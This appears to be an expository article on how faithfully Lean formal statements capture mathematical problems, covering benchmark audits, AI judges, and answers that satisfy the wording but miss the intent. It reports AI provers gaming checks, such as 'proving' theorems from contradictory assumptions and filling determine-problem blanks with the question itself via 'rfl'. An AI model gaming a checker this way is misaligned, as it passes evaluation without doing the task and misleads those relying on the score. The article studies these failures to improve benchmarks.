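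In October, First Proof tried to reduce the burden by giving negative marks for wrong answers. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a declined problem scored zero. Anthropic's entry declined five problems and got three of the other five right.

AI judges cost less than human referees but can't replace them. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested three inexpensive models on 1,000 graded Olympiad proofs. Even when a proof needed approval from all three models, human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed. The models also had a correct solution to compare with, which nobody has for an open problem.

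### What the user of a safety proof needs to know

Unlike the Clay prizes' organisers, those running a safety challenge mainly want a guarantee that holds, and beautiful new ideas are a bonus. That favours the proof checker, and so does the pace of AI development. First Proof tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June and GPT-6 Astra in October. If a proof about a particular AI system had to wait two years for general acceptance, the system would probably be obsolete before anyone could rely on the result.

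However, whoever deploys the system has to make decisions that passing the check doesn't settle. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who receives a 20,000-line verification and the message "VERIFIED" but doesn't know the limits within which the program will work, or what happens when it exceeds them.

The first of these gaps is fairly easy to close, because the limits should be in the formal statement. In the water tank example, the theorem assumes that the pump adds at most 6 litres a minute. An operator who reads that assumption knows, without reading the proof, that the guarantee no longer applies if someone installs a stronger pump.

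To know what happens next, operators need to understand why the theorem is true. An operator who knows that the 94-litre cut-off leaves room for one more minute of pumping can work out that a pump delivering 6.5 litres a minute would overfill the 100-litre tank by at most half a litre, and that lowering the threshold to 93.5 would restore the guarantee. The operator couldn't work out either from the theorem alone. An AI system could prove a new theorem for the new pump, but somebody has to realise that they need one, and in an emergency they may have to act before it is proved.

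De Millo and colleagues also feared that people who trust a proof will remove other protections, which they called the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language for verified software. Its designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because verified programs shouldn't have any. The equivalent in AI safety would be switching off the monitor that detects when the world model is wrong. An operator who understands which assumptions the proof depends on is less likely to do that.

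A short, accurate explanation of the assumptions and the main reason the guarantee holds would meet most of the requirement for human understanding, without anyone having to follow millions of lines of Lean. Experts could grade that explanation while the kernel checks the proof. Their grades would be open to dispute, but they wouldn't affect whether the theorem is true.

Asking why a theorem holds can also expose a bad specification. Anyone who asks this about the theorem on Freer and Subramanian's access-control program will soon find that the program never lets anyone in, and so isn't worth paying for.

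## How often formal problem statements are wrong

The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis fills two lines, and experts vetted it closely because so much depended on it. Most formal statements get less attention. People who audit the common Lean benchmarks keep finding statements that are not *faithful*, meaning that they differ in meaning from the informal problems they translate. In one comparison, about one statement in twenty was unfaithful in the cleanest collection, and three in five were in the worst. Careful authors can get close to zero known errors, but they need months of expert time and several rounds of checking.

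### What the audits found

*Ground False*, a 2026 audit of 367 statements from ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate problems, found that 104 are mathematically false and so cannot be proved. Another 100 are not false but differ in meaning from the textbook problem. Together these make up 56% of the total. The auditors then checked six other benchmarks with a combination of Lean checks, a language model's judgement and human review, and found that the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60%. They attribute the variation mainly to how carefully people curated each collection. In the ProofNet result, the count of false statements is more reliable than the count of those that differ in meaning, because faithfulness is partly a matter of opinion.

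*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) covered much more material by using programs that scan Lean statements for known hazards. The programs produced 4,833 warnings on 10,318 items from 13 released versions of five benchmarks. In 398 cases, the paper had machine-checked evidence of a defect, such as a counterexample, contradictory assumptions or an axiom in the problem file.

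Neither number is an error rate. Seven of the 13 versions are copies of miniF2F, so its 488 problems account for 3,166 of the items, and the same mistake can be counted several times. A statement can also trigger several warnings, many of them harmless. Of the 398 certified defects, 199 are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench, and only 79 are counterexamples.

The checkers also miss many defects. They certified defects in only five statements of the original ProofNet, while *Ground False* counts 104 false statements there. The two teams may have used slightly different copies, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

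Copies of miniF2F also differ in quality. Ammanamanchi and colleagues certified 13 defects in an early Lean 4 version and none in a copy repaired by Harmonic, the company behind Aristotle. Google DeepMind keeps another repaired copy, *MiniF2F*, which omits all known false statements and strengthens many others to match the English. Researchers often don't say which copy they used, so two miniF2F scores may not be comparable.

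In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked all 488 miniF2F problems by hand. The Lean and English versions did not match for more than half of them, and 16 Lean statements were impossible to prove. They corrected over 300 statements and released miniF2F-v2 in two forms. The simpler form gives the contestant the answer to prove, while the competition form restores the original wording, so the contestant often has to find the answer too.

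The paper also tests how a complete system would do at an Olympiad. One AI model translates the English problem into Lean, a second tries to prove the translation, and people check the result against the original problem. A system gets no credit for proving a grossly simplified version. The paper's summary gives the best accuracy as 40% on the old benchmark and 70% on the new one, but those figures come from different provers. Goedel-V2 went from 49.2% to 69.7% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 went from 40.2% to 60.2%, so each gained about 20 points.

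The repairs did not make the problems easier. When the team also gave credit for grossly simplified versions, Goedel-V2's score fell slightly after the repairs, from 77.5% to 74.2%. Most of the 20-point gain therefore came from systems losing less credit for oversimplification.

Even after this repair, Ammanamanchi and colleagues certified eight defects, including three counterexamples, in each form of miniF2F-v2. But Ospanov and colleagues say they supply a Lean proof of every statement. A theorem with a valid proof can't have a counterexample, so either the two teams looked at different releases or one of them is wrong.

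*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) describes the most careful effort so far to formalise theorem statements. The team, which included Kevin Buzzard, spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main results of 50 papers from the Annals, one of the top journals in pure mathematics. People with experience of both Lean and the relevant mathematics reviewed every statement in depth. The team then ran three rounds of AI audits and found mistakes that the reviewers had missed in the Lean versions of 11 papers, more than a fifth of the total.

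For seven other papers, the AI audits found that the published theorem was itself false as written because it omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem bounds a positive number by a multiple of log ℓ, which is 0 when ℓ = 1. Any specialist would know to exclude that case, but a Lean statement has to exclude it explicitly.

Before releasing the statements, Browning and colleagues fixed every mistake they had found. By October, nobody had found another, and outside participants had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements, so at least those 40 are not false. This is good evidence that people can state research mathematics faithfully if they are willing to commit the resources.

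Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* (2026) is a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them about unsolved problems. An audit of a fixed set of 100 found 14 that did not faithfully express the intended problem, a count the maintainers treat as a lower bound. Seven were at least as hard as the intended problems, four were impossible to prove and three were weaker than intended.

Many contributors to the collection now use AI tools to write statements. In a test set from *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), annotators judged only 1,142 of 3,752 model-written translations (about 30%) equivalent to the original. Models have improved enormously since then, but somebody still has to check what they write.

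### The kinds of mistake

The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* sorted 291 corrected statements by cause:

| Cause | What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | The translator dropped a condition or used the wrong logical connective | 140 |
| Semantic | A Lean operation or type differs from the ordinary one | 103 |
| Implicit convention | The source omits a condition that experts take for granted | 23 |
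| Reporting | The problem changed as people repeated it, usually through a typo | 15 |
| Syntactic | Lean read the symbols differently, for example because of missing brackets | 9 |
| Mathematical | The source itself contains a mathematical error | 1 |

Browning and colleagues count 511 merged corrections in the same repository, so the table probably isn't complete. In 252 of the 291 cases, the English was clear and the translator made the mistake.

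Subtraction is a common source of errors in formal statements because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. For example, the identity n − 1 + 1 = n holds in ordinary arithmetic but fails for Lean's natural numbers at n = 0, where the left side is 0 + 1 = 1.

One problem in FormalMATH, a collection of 5,560 statements, is true in ordinary arithmetic but false in Lean, where subtracting natural numbers gives 0 whenever the result would be negative. M is the set of numbers of the form a² + 1, and N is the set of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, M is {2, 5, 10, 17, ...} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, ...}, so N contains everything in M plus the number 1. The Lean statement formalizes the same claim with natural numbers, so when b is 1, 2 or 3, b² − 4b is 0 and the whole expression is 5. N becomes {5, 10, 17, ...}, and the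 statement is false because M contains 2 and N does not.

Division by zero, which also gives 0, causes similar trouble. The claim that x/x = 1 for every real number x fails at x = 0 in both ordinary mathematics and Lean. But the claim that 1/x is never 0 is true in ordinary mathematics and fails in Lean at x = 0.

**Contradictory assumptions.** A statement is *vacuous* if its assumptions can never all hold. It is then true whatever its conclusion says, since a contradiction implies anything. Thomas Zhu found an example in miniF2F and described it in a reply to Rute (2025), in *ProverBench*, a thread on the Lean forum. The original problem says that the fourth root of 11, raised to the power 3x − 3, equals 1/5, and asks for the same root raised to the power 6x + 2. This was the Lean version:

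```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25 := by
  sorry
```

Lean treats the exponent `1 / 4` as division of natural numbers, which discards the remainder and gives 0. So 11 to that power is 1, and 1 to any power is 1. The assumption `h` therefore reduces to 1 = 1/5. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 derived a contradiction from it and "proved" the theorem without doing any of the intended algebra. The kernel correctly accepted this proof. Kimina-Prover, a rival system, didn't find the contradiction and failed the problem, so it got the lower score.

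A subtler case comes from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. One problem concerns an infinite word whose smallest period is N. To say that N is the smallest, the translator wrote that no number below N is a period. But 0 is below N, and shifting a word by 0 places never changes it, so 0 always counts as a period in Lean and no word can satisfy the assumption. Requiring the smaller number to be greater than 0 fixes the statement.

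**Axioms.** ProverBench has a cruder version of this fault. One problem concerns a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The translator left T arbitrary and declared these two facts as axioms. The axioms therefore apply to every linear function, including the one that always returns 0, which gives 0 = 3, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. Some of the benchmark's other axioms appear less serious, since they supply part (a) of a problem for use in part (b), but an ordinary assumption would have served the same purpose without the risk.

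A translator can also leave out part of what the contestant has to show. One competition problem is to find the maximum of an expression, which is 112. MiniF2F's Lean version required only a proof that the expression is at most 112. It didn't require a proof that the expression can equal 112, so the statement would also have been true with 200 in its place. Problem 6 of the 1983 Olympiad is to prove an inequality about triangles and determine when equality holds. The original Lean version omitted the second task.

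**Missing assumptions.** Another CombiBench problem is to prove that the pairs formed from 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. The first Lean version left out the assumption that the points are distinct. Without it, all the points could be in the same place, and there would be only one midpoint.

Sometimes the English problem statement is already wrong before it is formalized in Lean. One ProverBench problem gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Substituting y = u + 2x into the equation gives u² − 3x² = 1. This is Pell's equation, and its standard solutions come from u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, so the source has swapped x and u. For example, x = 1 and y = 4 solve the original equation, with u = 2. The left side of the correct formula is then 2 + √3, which is the case n = 1, while the left side of the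 source's formula is 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3.

The Lean version adds two mistakes. It omits the condition u = y − 2x, so u can be any whole number, and it requires the formula to hold for every n rather than for some n. Even the corrected formula has to allow a minus sign and negative values of n to cover the solution x = 1, y = 0, where u = −2.

### Why errors can raise or lower a score

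A false statement lowers scores because no contestant can prove it. With 104 false statements among 367, a perfect prover could solve at most 263, or about 72%. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this effect on 20 problems from four datasets, all with certified defects. Two AI provers solved none of the original statements, which were unprovable. After the team corrected the statements by hand, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. They solved so few because many of the corrected problems were too hard for these models, which are weak by the standards of late 2026.

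Vacuous statements and dropped conclusions have the opposite effect, because provers get credit for little or no work. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested provers on a corrected copy of ProofNet, in which people had strengthened the weakened statements, and pass rates fell.

Dropping an assumption extends a theorem to more cases and often makes it false, as with the 997 points. Ammanamanchi and colleagues put missing assumptions and missing conclusions in one category and say that such errors typically make a problem easier, which is right only for missing conclusions.

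Faulty statements can both raise and lower scores on the same benchmark. In the test half of miniF2F, Ospanov and colleagues classed 45 problems as excessively simplified. Goedel-V2 proved 42 of them before the repair and 36 afterwards. Another 13 problems had been impossible, and it proved eight of them once they were repaired. The overall score, which fell from 82% to 74.2%, doesn't show this improvement.

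In a benchmark with hundreds of problems, errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but a prize for a single theorem has no other problems to offset an error.

### Checks that software can run

The simplest check is to look for a counterexample. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' software tries small values, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10, and reports any that satisfy the assumptions but not the conclusion. It would immediately catch the error in n − 1 + 1 = n. It is much less useful for a claim about all metric spaces, which have no short list of examples to try. That probably explains why it caught so few of ProofNet's false statements.

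A counterexample proves that a statement is wrong, but it doesn't locate every mistake. One ProverBench problem is to prove that, for a prime p, the product of k² + 1 for k from 1 to p − 1 leaves remainder 4 or 0 when divided by p, depending on p. In Rute's thread, Niels Voss showed that the Lean version fails at p = 2, which the translator had forgotten to exclude. Excluding p = 2 would still leave the theorem false, because the Lean product runs from 0 to p − 2 instead of from 1 to p − 1, so at p = 7 the remainder is 2 instead of 4. The English version is also wrong at p = 3, since dividing by 3 can't leave remainder 4.

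To test for vacuity, the software tries to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. For the problem about the fourth root of 11, a single Lean command finds one. If the software doesn't find a contradiction, one may still exist, but the organiser can rule that out by proving that at least one example satisfies all the assumptions. In the CombiBench problem, anyone who had tried to write down a word that satisfied the assumptions would have discovered that none exists.

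Other checks look for error-prone Lean code. For every subtraction a − b of natural numbers, Ammanamanchi and colleagues' software tries to prove that a ≥ b and issues a warning if it fails. They also recommend turning off a feature that lets Lean silently create a new variable when it meets an undeclared name. In a ProverBench problem about which numbers divide xᵐ + yⁿ, the translator called this sum z in an assumption and then used z again in the conclusion, where it was undefined. Lean created a new z that could be any number, which made the theorem false.

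A powerful AI prover can test a statement more thoroughly. *Formal Conjectures* regularly runs AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean-based system, to try to both prove and disprove each statement in its collection. A suspiciously easy proof or disproof usually means that the translation is wrong. In a forum exchange (Poiroux and Rute, 2024), Rute suggested that ProofNet should have asked contestants to prove or disprove each statement. A false statement would then be a solvable problem, though not the intended one.

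New definitions need tests, because a mistake in a definition affects every statement that uses it. *Formal Conjectures* once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring every coefficient to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. A one-line test that x + 1 qualifies would have exposed the mistake. The collection now contains 2,144 test statements and 608 basic facts about new definitions, which together make up 36% of the collection.

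### Reference proofs

Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025) argue in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* that all benchmark creators should publish a formal proof of each statement. A proof would show that the statement is true, and whoever writes it would likely notice if the assumptions contradict each other. They estimate that one person who knows Lean could write proofs for all of miniF2F in several months, but people were still finding unprovable statements in it four years after its release.

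They also describe an embarrassing case in which the developers of an AI prover showcased its proof of a problem from an Olympiad shortlist. The Lean statement contained a false assumption, from which the AI derived a contradiction. Nobody on the team seems to have read the proof closely enough to notice.

The usual objection to publishing proofs is that they end up in the training data of later models, which is why PutnamBench asks its users to keep proofs private. Yousefzadeh and Cao reply that secrecy slows the field down and that training a model to reproduce long proofs is harder than people assume. A contest organiser could avoid the dispute by writing the proofs in advance and publishing them only when the contest ends.

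Formal statements are harder to check when a prize is for an open problem, because nobody has a reference proof. The organiser can still prove easy special cases and known variants, as *Formal Conjectures* does. If an easy case is false, something is wrong with the statement or its definitions. But passing these tests is weaker evidence that the statement is correct than a complete proof would be.

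A proof also doesn't show that a formal statement is faithful to the original problem. One multiple-choice problem in miniF2F asks for the value of an expression that equals 2. The choices in the English version include 0, 1, 2 and log₂ 5. In the repaired competition form printed by Ospanov and colleagues, the Lean version offers 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. Since 2 is on the list, the theorem is true and has a proof. A search for counterexamples or contradictions would find nothing wrong, but a person comparing the two lists would see the mistake in seconds.

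### What still needs a reader

AI models can do some of this reading. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave several models 92 problems with known errors and asked about six kinds of error in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. GPT-5.2 caught 91%, and 24% of its reports were correct. These models were therefore useful for deciding what a person should check first, but they reported far too many false errors to judge the statements on their own. They did worst when the Lean version included everything it should but got the logic wrong.

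Ospanov and colleagues found that an automated judge approved about 97% of the Lean translations by a system called Herald, while human experts approved 66%. The judge turns the Lean back into English and asks a language model to compare the result with the original statement. It tended to dismiss small differences that changed the meaning.

Those were 2025 models. The audits by Browning and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, which found mistakes that a team of specialists had missed in 11 papers. The models were told to test special cases and look for unexpectedly simple proofs or disproofs, so they could support some of their objections with Lean code. People then reviewed every finding. The paper doesn't give the number of false alarms, but even a fairly high rate would be manageable for a set of 50 statements.

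The person who makes the final comparison has to know what the problem was supposed to mean, which sometimes requires asking. Browning and colleagues wrote to a paper's authors when they were unsure what it meant. They noticed that specialists in some fields rely on conventions they never state. For example, "solution of an equation" can mean several different things, and when the paper doesn't make clear which is meant, comparing the Lean with the printed text can't settle it.

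Attempts to formalise a problem can also show that the original question was incomplete. Problem 978 in the online collection of Paul Erdős's problems asked whether a certain property holds for infinitely many numbers. After several people tried to state it in Lean, the question gained conditions that nobody had written down before.

Experts can also disagree about which of two versions is faithful. A 1990 competition problem asks for the positive solution of an equation with three fractions. The old miniF2F version included assumptions that the three denominators are not zero. Ospanov and colleagues deleted them because the original problem doesn't mention them and the theorem is true without them. Joseph Myers explained in Rute's thread that his convention is to add such assumptions, though he allows authors to omit them if they are obvious enough. Both positions are reasonable. The prover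 has more work without the assumptions, because it must also rule out the cases where a denominator is zero and Lean treats the fraction as 0.

An organiser can settle such questions by publishing the statement early and letting people object. *Formal Conjectures* already works this way for some famous problems. When OpenAI put its Navier–Stokes result into Lean, it used the statement from that collection and changed only technical details such as notation and imports. The maintainers also check any claimed proof of an open problem by hand, in case it proves a mistranslated version of the problem.

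Many theorems don't yet have a formal statement that others could check. Browning and colleagues rated all 207 papers that the journal had published since 2020 by how hard it would be to state their main results in Lean. Mathlib already had all the necessary definitions for 40 of the papers, while writing the definitions for another 30 would be a major research project in itself.

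## Answers that satisfy the wording but miss the purpose

A formal statement can match its source exactly and still accept an answer that nobody wanted. This happens when the original wording is weaker than the problem people had in mind, and a strong solver finds an answer that satisfies only the wording. These answers range from worthless tricks to one of the most celebrated theorems of 2026.

### Problems that ask for an unknown answer

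A *determine problem* asks the contestant to find a number, set or function and to prove that it is right. Suppose a contest asks for every natural number n such that n² + 6 = 5n. The answers are 2 and 3, since 4 + 6 = 10 and 9 + 6 = 15. An organiser could write this in Lean in two ways:

```lean
-- the organiser supplies the answer
theorem answer_given (n : ℕ) : n ^ 2 + 6 = 5 * n ↔ n = 2 ∨ n = 3 := by
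  sorry

-- the contestant supplies the answer
abbrev answer : Set ℕ := sorry

theorem answer_open : {n : ℕ | n ^ 2 + 6 = 5 * n} = answer := by
  sorry
```

The first version is easier than the human contest because it gives away what a human would have to discover. The second has two blanks, and the organiser hopes that the contestant will put `{2, 3}` in the first one. But a contestant can also do this:

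```lean
abbrev answer : Set ℕ := {n : ℕ | n ^ 2 + 6 = 5 * n}

theorem answer_open : {n : ℕ | n ^ 2 + 6 = 5 * n} = answer := rfl
```

Here the contestant answers "the numbers that solve the equation". Lean's kernel accepts the proof, `rfl`, which shows that a thing equals itself.

A better kernel would not help, because every correct answer is mathematically equal to the restated question. An honest contestant who answers {2, 3} has to prove that this is the same set as the set of numbers that solve the equation. The two answers differ only in how the contestant writes them.

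Organisers could insist on an explicit list of numbers, which would work for this problem but not for one that asks which odd primes are the sum of two squares. The textbook answer is the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, which is a condition, as the question was. A mathematician can see that the answer's condition is informative and that repeating the question's isn't, but that judgement is hard to turn into a rule.

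*Compfiles*, a public collection of Olympiad-style problems and solutions in Lean, relies on a person to judge whether an answer is a real one. Its files mark the unknown part of each problem with the word `determine`. The checking program verifies a submitted proof and then prints what the contestant supplied for that part. For problem 2 of the 2022 Olympiad, which asks for all functions with a certain property, it prints `{fun x => 1 / x}`, which a judge can easily recognise as a real answer. The developers intended the program as a possible grader for the IMO Grand Challenge, whose organisers had originally hoped to do without human judges.

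AI provers do use this trick. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) rewrote two collections of competition problems so that the Lean statements no longer contained the answers. When they gave a prover the version with two blanks, it frequently copied the problem's own conditions into the answer. One such proof, for a problem from the 2009 Olympiad shortlist, consisted of `rfl`. The researchers checked the results by hand and didn't count these proofs.

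They also measured how much hiding the answer reduces scores. The prover was Goedel-Prover-V2, and it had 32 attempts at each problem:

| What the prover received | miniF2F test half (244 problems) | PutnamBench (660 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement with the answer included | 215 | 43 |
| Statement with the answer left blank | 57 | 23 |
| Statement with an answer from a separate language model | 201 | 36 |

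The fall from 215 to 57 overstates how much the answers were worth. About a fifth of the miniF2F problems have no answer to find, so hiding answers doesn't affect them. On the rest, the language model found the right answer every time, perhaps because it had already seen the answers to these old, public problems. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to training, since the provers were trained on statements with one blank and did badly on statements with two. Once another model had filled in the answer, the score recovered almost completely.

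On PutnamBench, which is harder, the proofs were the main obstacle. The language model got 293 of 340 answers right, or 86%, but the combined system proved only 19 of those 340 problems. So including the answers in the problem statements doesn't necessarily inflate a score by much. Contest organisers should still hide the answers, because for some problems the answer may be much harder to find than to prove.

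Leaving the answer open can also restore a missing proof requirement. The old miniF2F version of a 1962 Olympiad inequality problem required a proof that every solution lies in a certain range, but not that every number in the range is a solution. A contestant who has to prove that the solution set equals their answer must prove both.

### Erdős problem 124

On 30 November 2025 the Lean forum learned that Harmonic's Aristotle had proved a problem of Paul Erdős's that had been open for nearly 30 years. In the forum thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone who cared about Erdős's problems to confirm that the statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, replied within three hours that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had asked the question in two versions and Aristotle had proved the easier one.

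The problem starts with a few whole numbers, each at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7. Subtract 1 from each and add the reciprocals: 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem applies whenever this total is at least 1. Now list the powers of each number:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, ...
- 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, ...
- 1, 7, 49, 343, ...

Can every sufficiently large whole number be written as a sum of entries from these lists, with each entry used at most once?

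If the lists start with 1, as they do here, the answer is yes and the proof is short. Merging the lists in order gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Suppose the entries before x can make every number up to their total. If x is at most one more than that total, adding x to those sums extends the run without a gap. So it is enough to show that the entries before x always add up to at least x − 1.

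For a single base d, the powers below x add up to (P − 1)/(d − 1), where P is the first power of d that is not below x. Since P is at least x, this sum is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding over all the bases gives at least (x − 1) times the sum of the reciprocals 1/(d − 1). That sum is at least 1, so the total is at least x − 1, which completes the proof. For example, the entries below 16 add up to 26, and only 15 is needed.

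The harder version leaves out the 1s, so the lists start at 3, 4 and 7 (or at some higher power). Each base then contributes 1 less to the total, and with three bases the argument guarantees only x − 4, which is not enough to rule out gaps. No combination makes 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8, and the short proof doesn't show whether the gaps ever stop.

Burr, Erdős and colleagues had asked the harder question in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (1996). Bloom explained in Nguyễn's thread that the easier version came from two fairly obscure problem collections that Erdős wrote alone in 1997. He suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder question and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. There is also some evidence against this explanation, since the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument. Its four authors may never have noticed that argument, so Erdős could have asked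 the easy question deliberately without knowing it was easy.

A better translation into Lean would not have prevented the result. Buzzard at first suspected a fault in Google DeepMind's formal statement, but Bloom confirmed that the version Aristotle proved correctly expressed a question Erdős had published. An auditor who compared the Lean statement with the 1997 text would have approved it. To notice that something was wrong, the auditor would also have had to read the 1996 paper or try to solve the problem.

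Few people had tried to solve the problem. Bloom said that he had put it on his website and moved on. He rated the solution at about the level of a competition problem and thought it might have appeared in a competition. So its decades as an open question are very weak evidence that it was hard.

### Navier–Stokes and the outside force

The Navier–Stokes case is much less clear-cut. The problem is famous, its official wording had been public for 26 years, and the answer that satisfied that wording was a major theorem.

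The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The prize problem is about whether a flow that starts out smooth can *blow up*, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so a blowup would mark a point where the equations stop describing them. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description in 2000. It offers four statements, and a proof of any one of them solves the problem:

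| Statement | Space | Outside force | What the solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite in all directions | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
| B | A box that repeats in all directions | None | The same as A |
| C | Infinite in all directions | Any smooth force | Some smooth start and force have no flow that stays smooth forever |
| D | A box that repeats in all directions | Any smooth force | The same as C |

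A and C could both be true. A is the claim that no flow blows up without a force, and C is the claim that some flow blows up when a smooth force is allowed. If A is false, C must be true, because a force of zero is smooth. But C doesn't imply that A is false, since the flow that blows up may need a nonzero force. Two people could therefore solve the official problem with answers that sound contradictory.

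A force makes it easier to construct a blowup because the solver can choose the motion first and then calculate the force that would produce it. Suppose a quantity x changes at a rate of −x plus the force, so that it shrinks when left alone. A solver who wants x to blow up at time 1 can choose x = 1/(1 − t). Its rate of change is 1/(1 − t)², so the force has to be 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t). This force also becomes infinite at time 1, so the blowup in x is unsurprising. Statements C and D rule out this kind of answer by requiring a smooth force. The solver must therefore find a motion in which the terms of the equations become enormous but cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

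Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to do most of this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they stacked infinitely many well-behaved flows to produce a blowup. The force in each layer was smooth, but the combined force was too rough for the prize. OpenAI's agents overcame this last obstacle. Their fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite.

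On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that this proved statements C and D and so resolved the prize problem, and said it did not intend to claim the prize. OpenAI was open about the force, and explained that it had tried every official version of the problem at once by giving A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. There was also a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had announced related results with Levent Alpöge 12 hours earlier, suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from work the two had done using its models. OpenAI denied having looked at that work.

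Many experts were unhappy with the force. Two weeks later, Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most of them think of the problem without a force, because they want to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, agreed that OpenAI had settled the Clay problem but said that "the most important problem is unsolved". On 18 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without a force. The force it needs is also so contrived that nothing like it could occur in nature.

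Córdoba replied that every fluid we know of is subject to some outside force, so including one "makes complete sense". This is a fair defence of including a force, but a weaker one of a force designed to cause a blowup. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled. He also explained that the official problem has no walls because a wall may be responsible for a blowup near it, but without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". Critics could similarly argue that the force, rather than the fluid, may be responsible for the blowup.

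Statement C is hard to call a slip, though. Fefferman listed it separately and attached conditions to the force, so he had clearly thought about forces. According to Howlett, few people seem to have considered that solutions to the equations might blow up only with a force. In that case, C would be true without settling what the experts wanted to know.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* inferred from OpenAI's decision not to claim the money that the company doubted its proof met the criteria. That inference seems weak, since statement C explicitly allows a force and the company had other reasons to avoid a fight over a million dollars. Scientific American more accurately called the problem solved "as written" and said that this left the Clay Mathematics Institute in a quandary. The institute said that month that it hoped people would come to understand the proof. Its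 rule on odd counterexamples doesn't cover this problem.

Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, complains instead that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. This matters to anyone who wants to rely on the written argument, but it wouldn't affect a contest scored by Lean, because the kernel checks only the Lean proof. He also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. But that result covers all possible texts, and the ambiguity about the force was easy to resolve, since anyone could read statement C or ask Fefferman.

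On 20 November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof, with a Lean version, of the harder result that the equations can blow up without any force. As Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, they used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao notes that this was one of the routes experts had expected to work, while hardly anyone had pursued the forced approach.

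### Why weak readings last, and what happens when someone finds one

The easy version of problem 124 stood for 28 years and statement C for 26, with the weaker reading of each in print the whole time. This was partly because mathematicians try to solve the problem they find interesting rather than the easiest one that fits the wording. A human contestant who wrote "the solutions are the numbers that solve the equation" would expect no marks, so nobody bothers to forbid such answers.

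An automated search usually stops at the first proof that the checker accepts. Weaker readings of a problem tend to have shorter proofs, so the search is likely to reach them first, even if nobody intends to cheat. A company can also try far more readings than a person would. OpenAI worked on all four Navier–Stokes statements because it had thousands of agents, whereas a single mathematician has limited time and would have to choose among them.

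In mathematics, such an answer can reveal what is wrong with a problem while doing little harm. Joseph Myers pointed out in Nguyễn's thread that when a problem's literal statement is much easier than intended, people can restate it to keep the idea and remove the easy argument. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now does this with two Lean theorems, one for lists that start with 1, which it credits to Boris Alexeev using Aristotle, and one for lists that start higher. Another forum member said that Aristotle had at least made the remaining collection of problems more interesting by removing an easy one.

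The Navier–Stokes episode was more expensive. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. But the mathematicians who wanted the unforced case could say so and keep working, and the forced result remained a theorem that others could use.

A prize organiser is in a slightly worse position, because they can restate the problem but may already have spent the money. They can hold some of it back for a corrected version, or have someone read the answer before they pay, as *Compfiles* recommends. Both precautions work because a disappointing answer is only a file and does no harm while people decide what to do about it.

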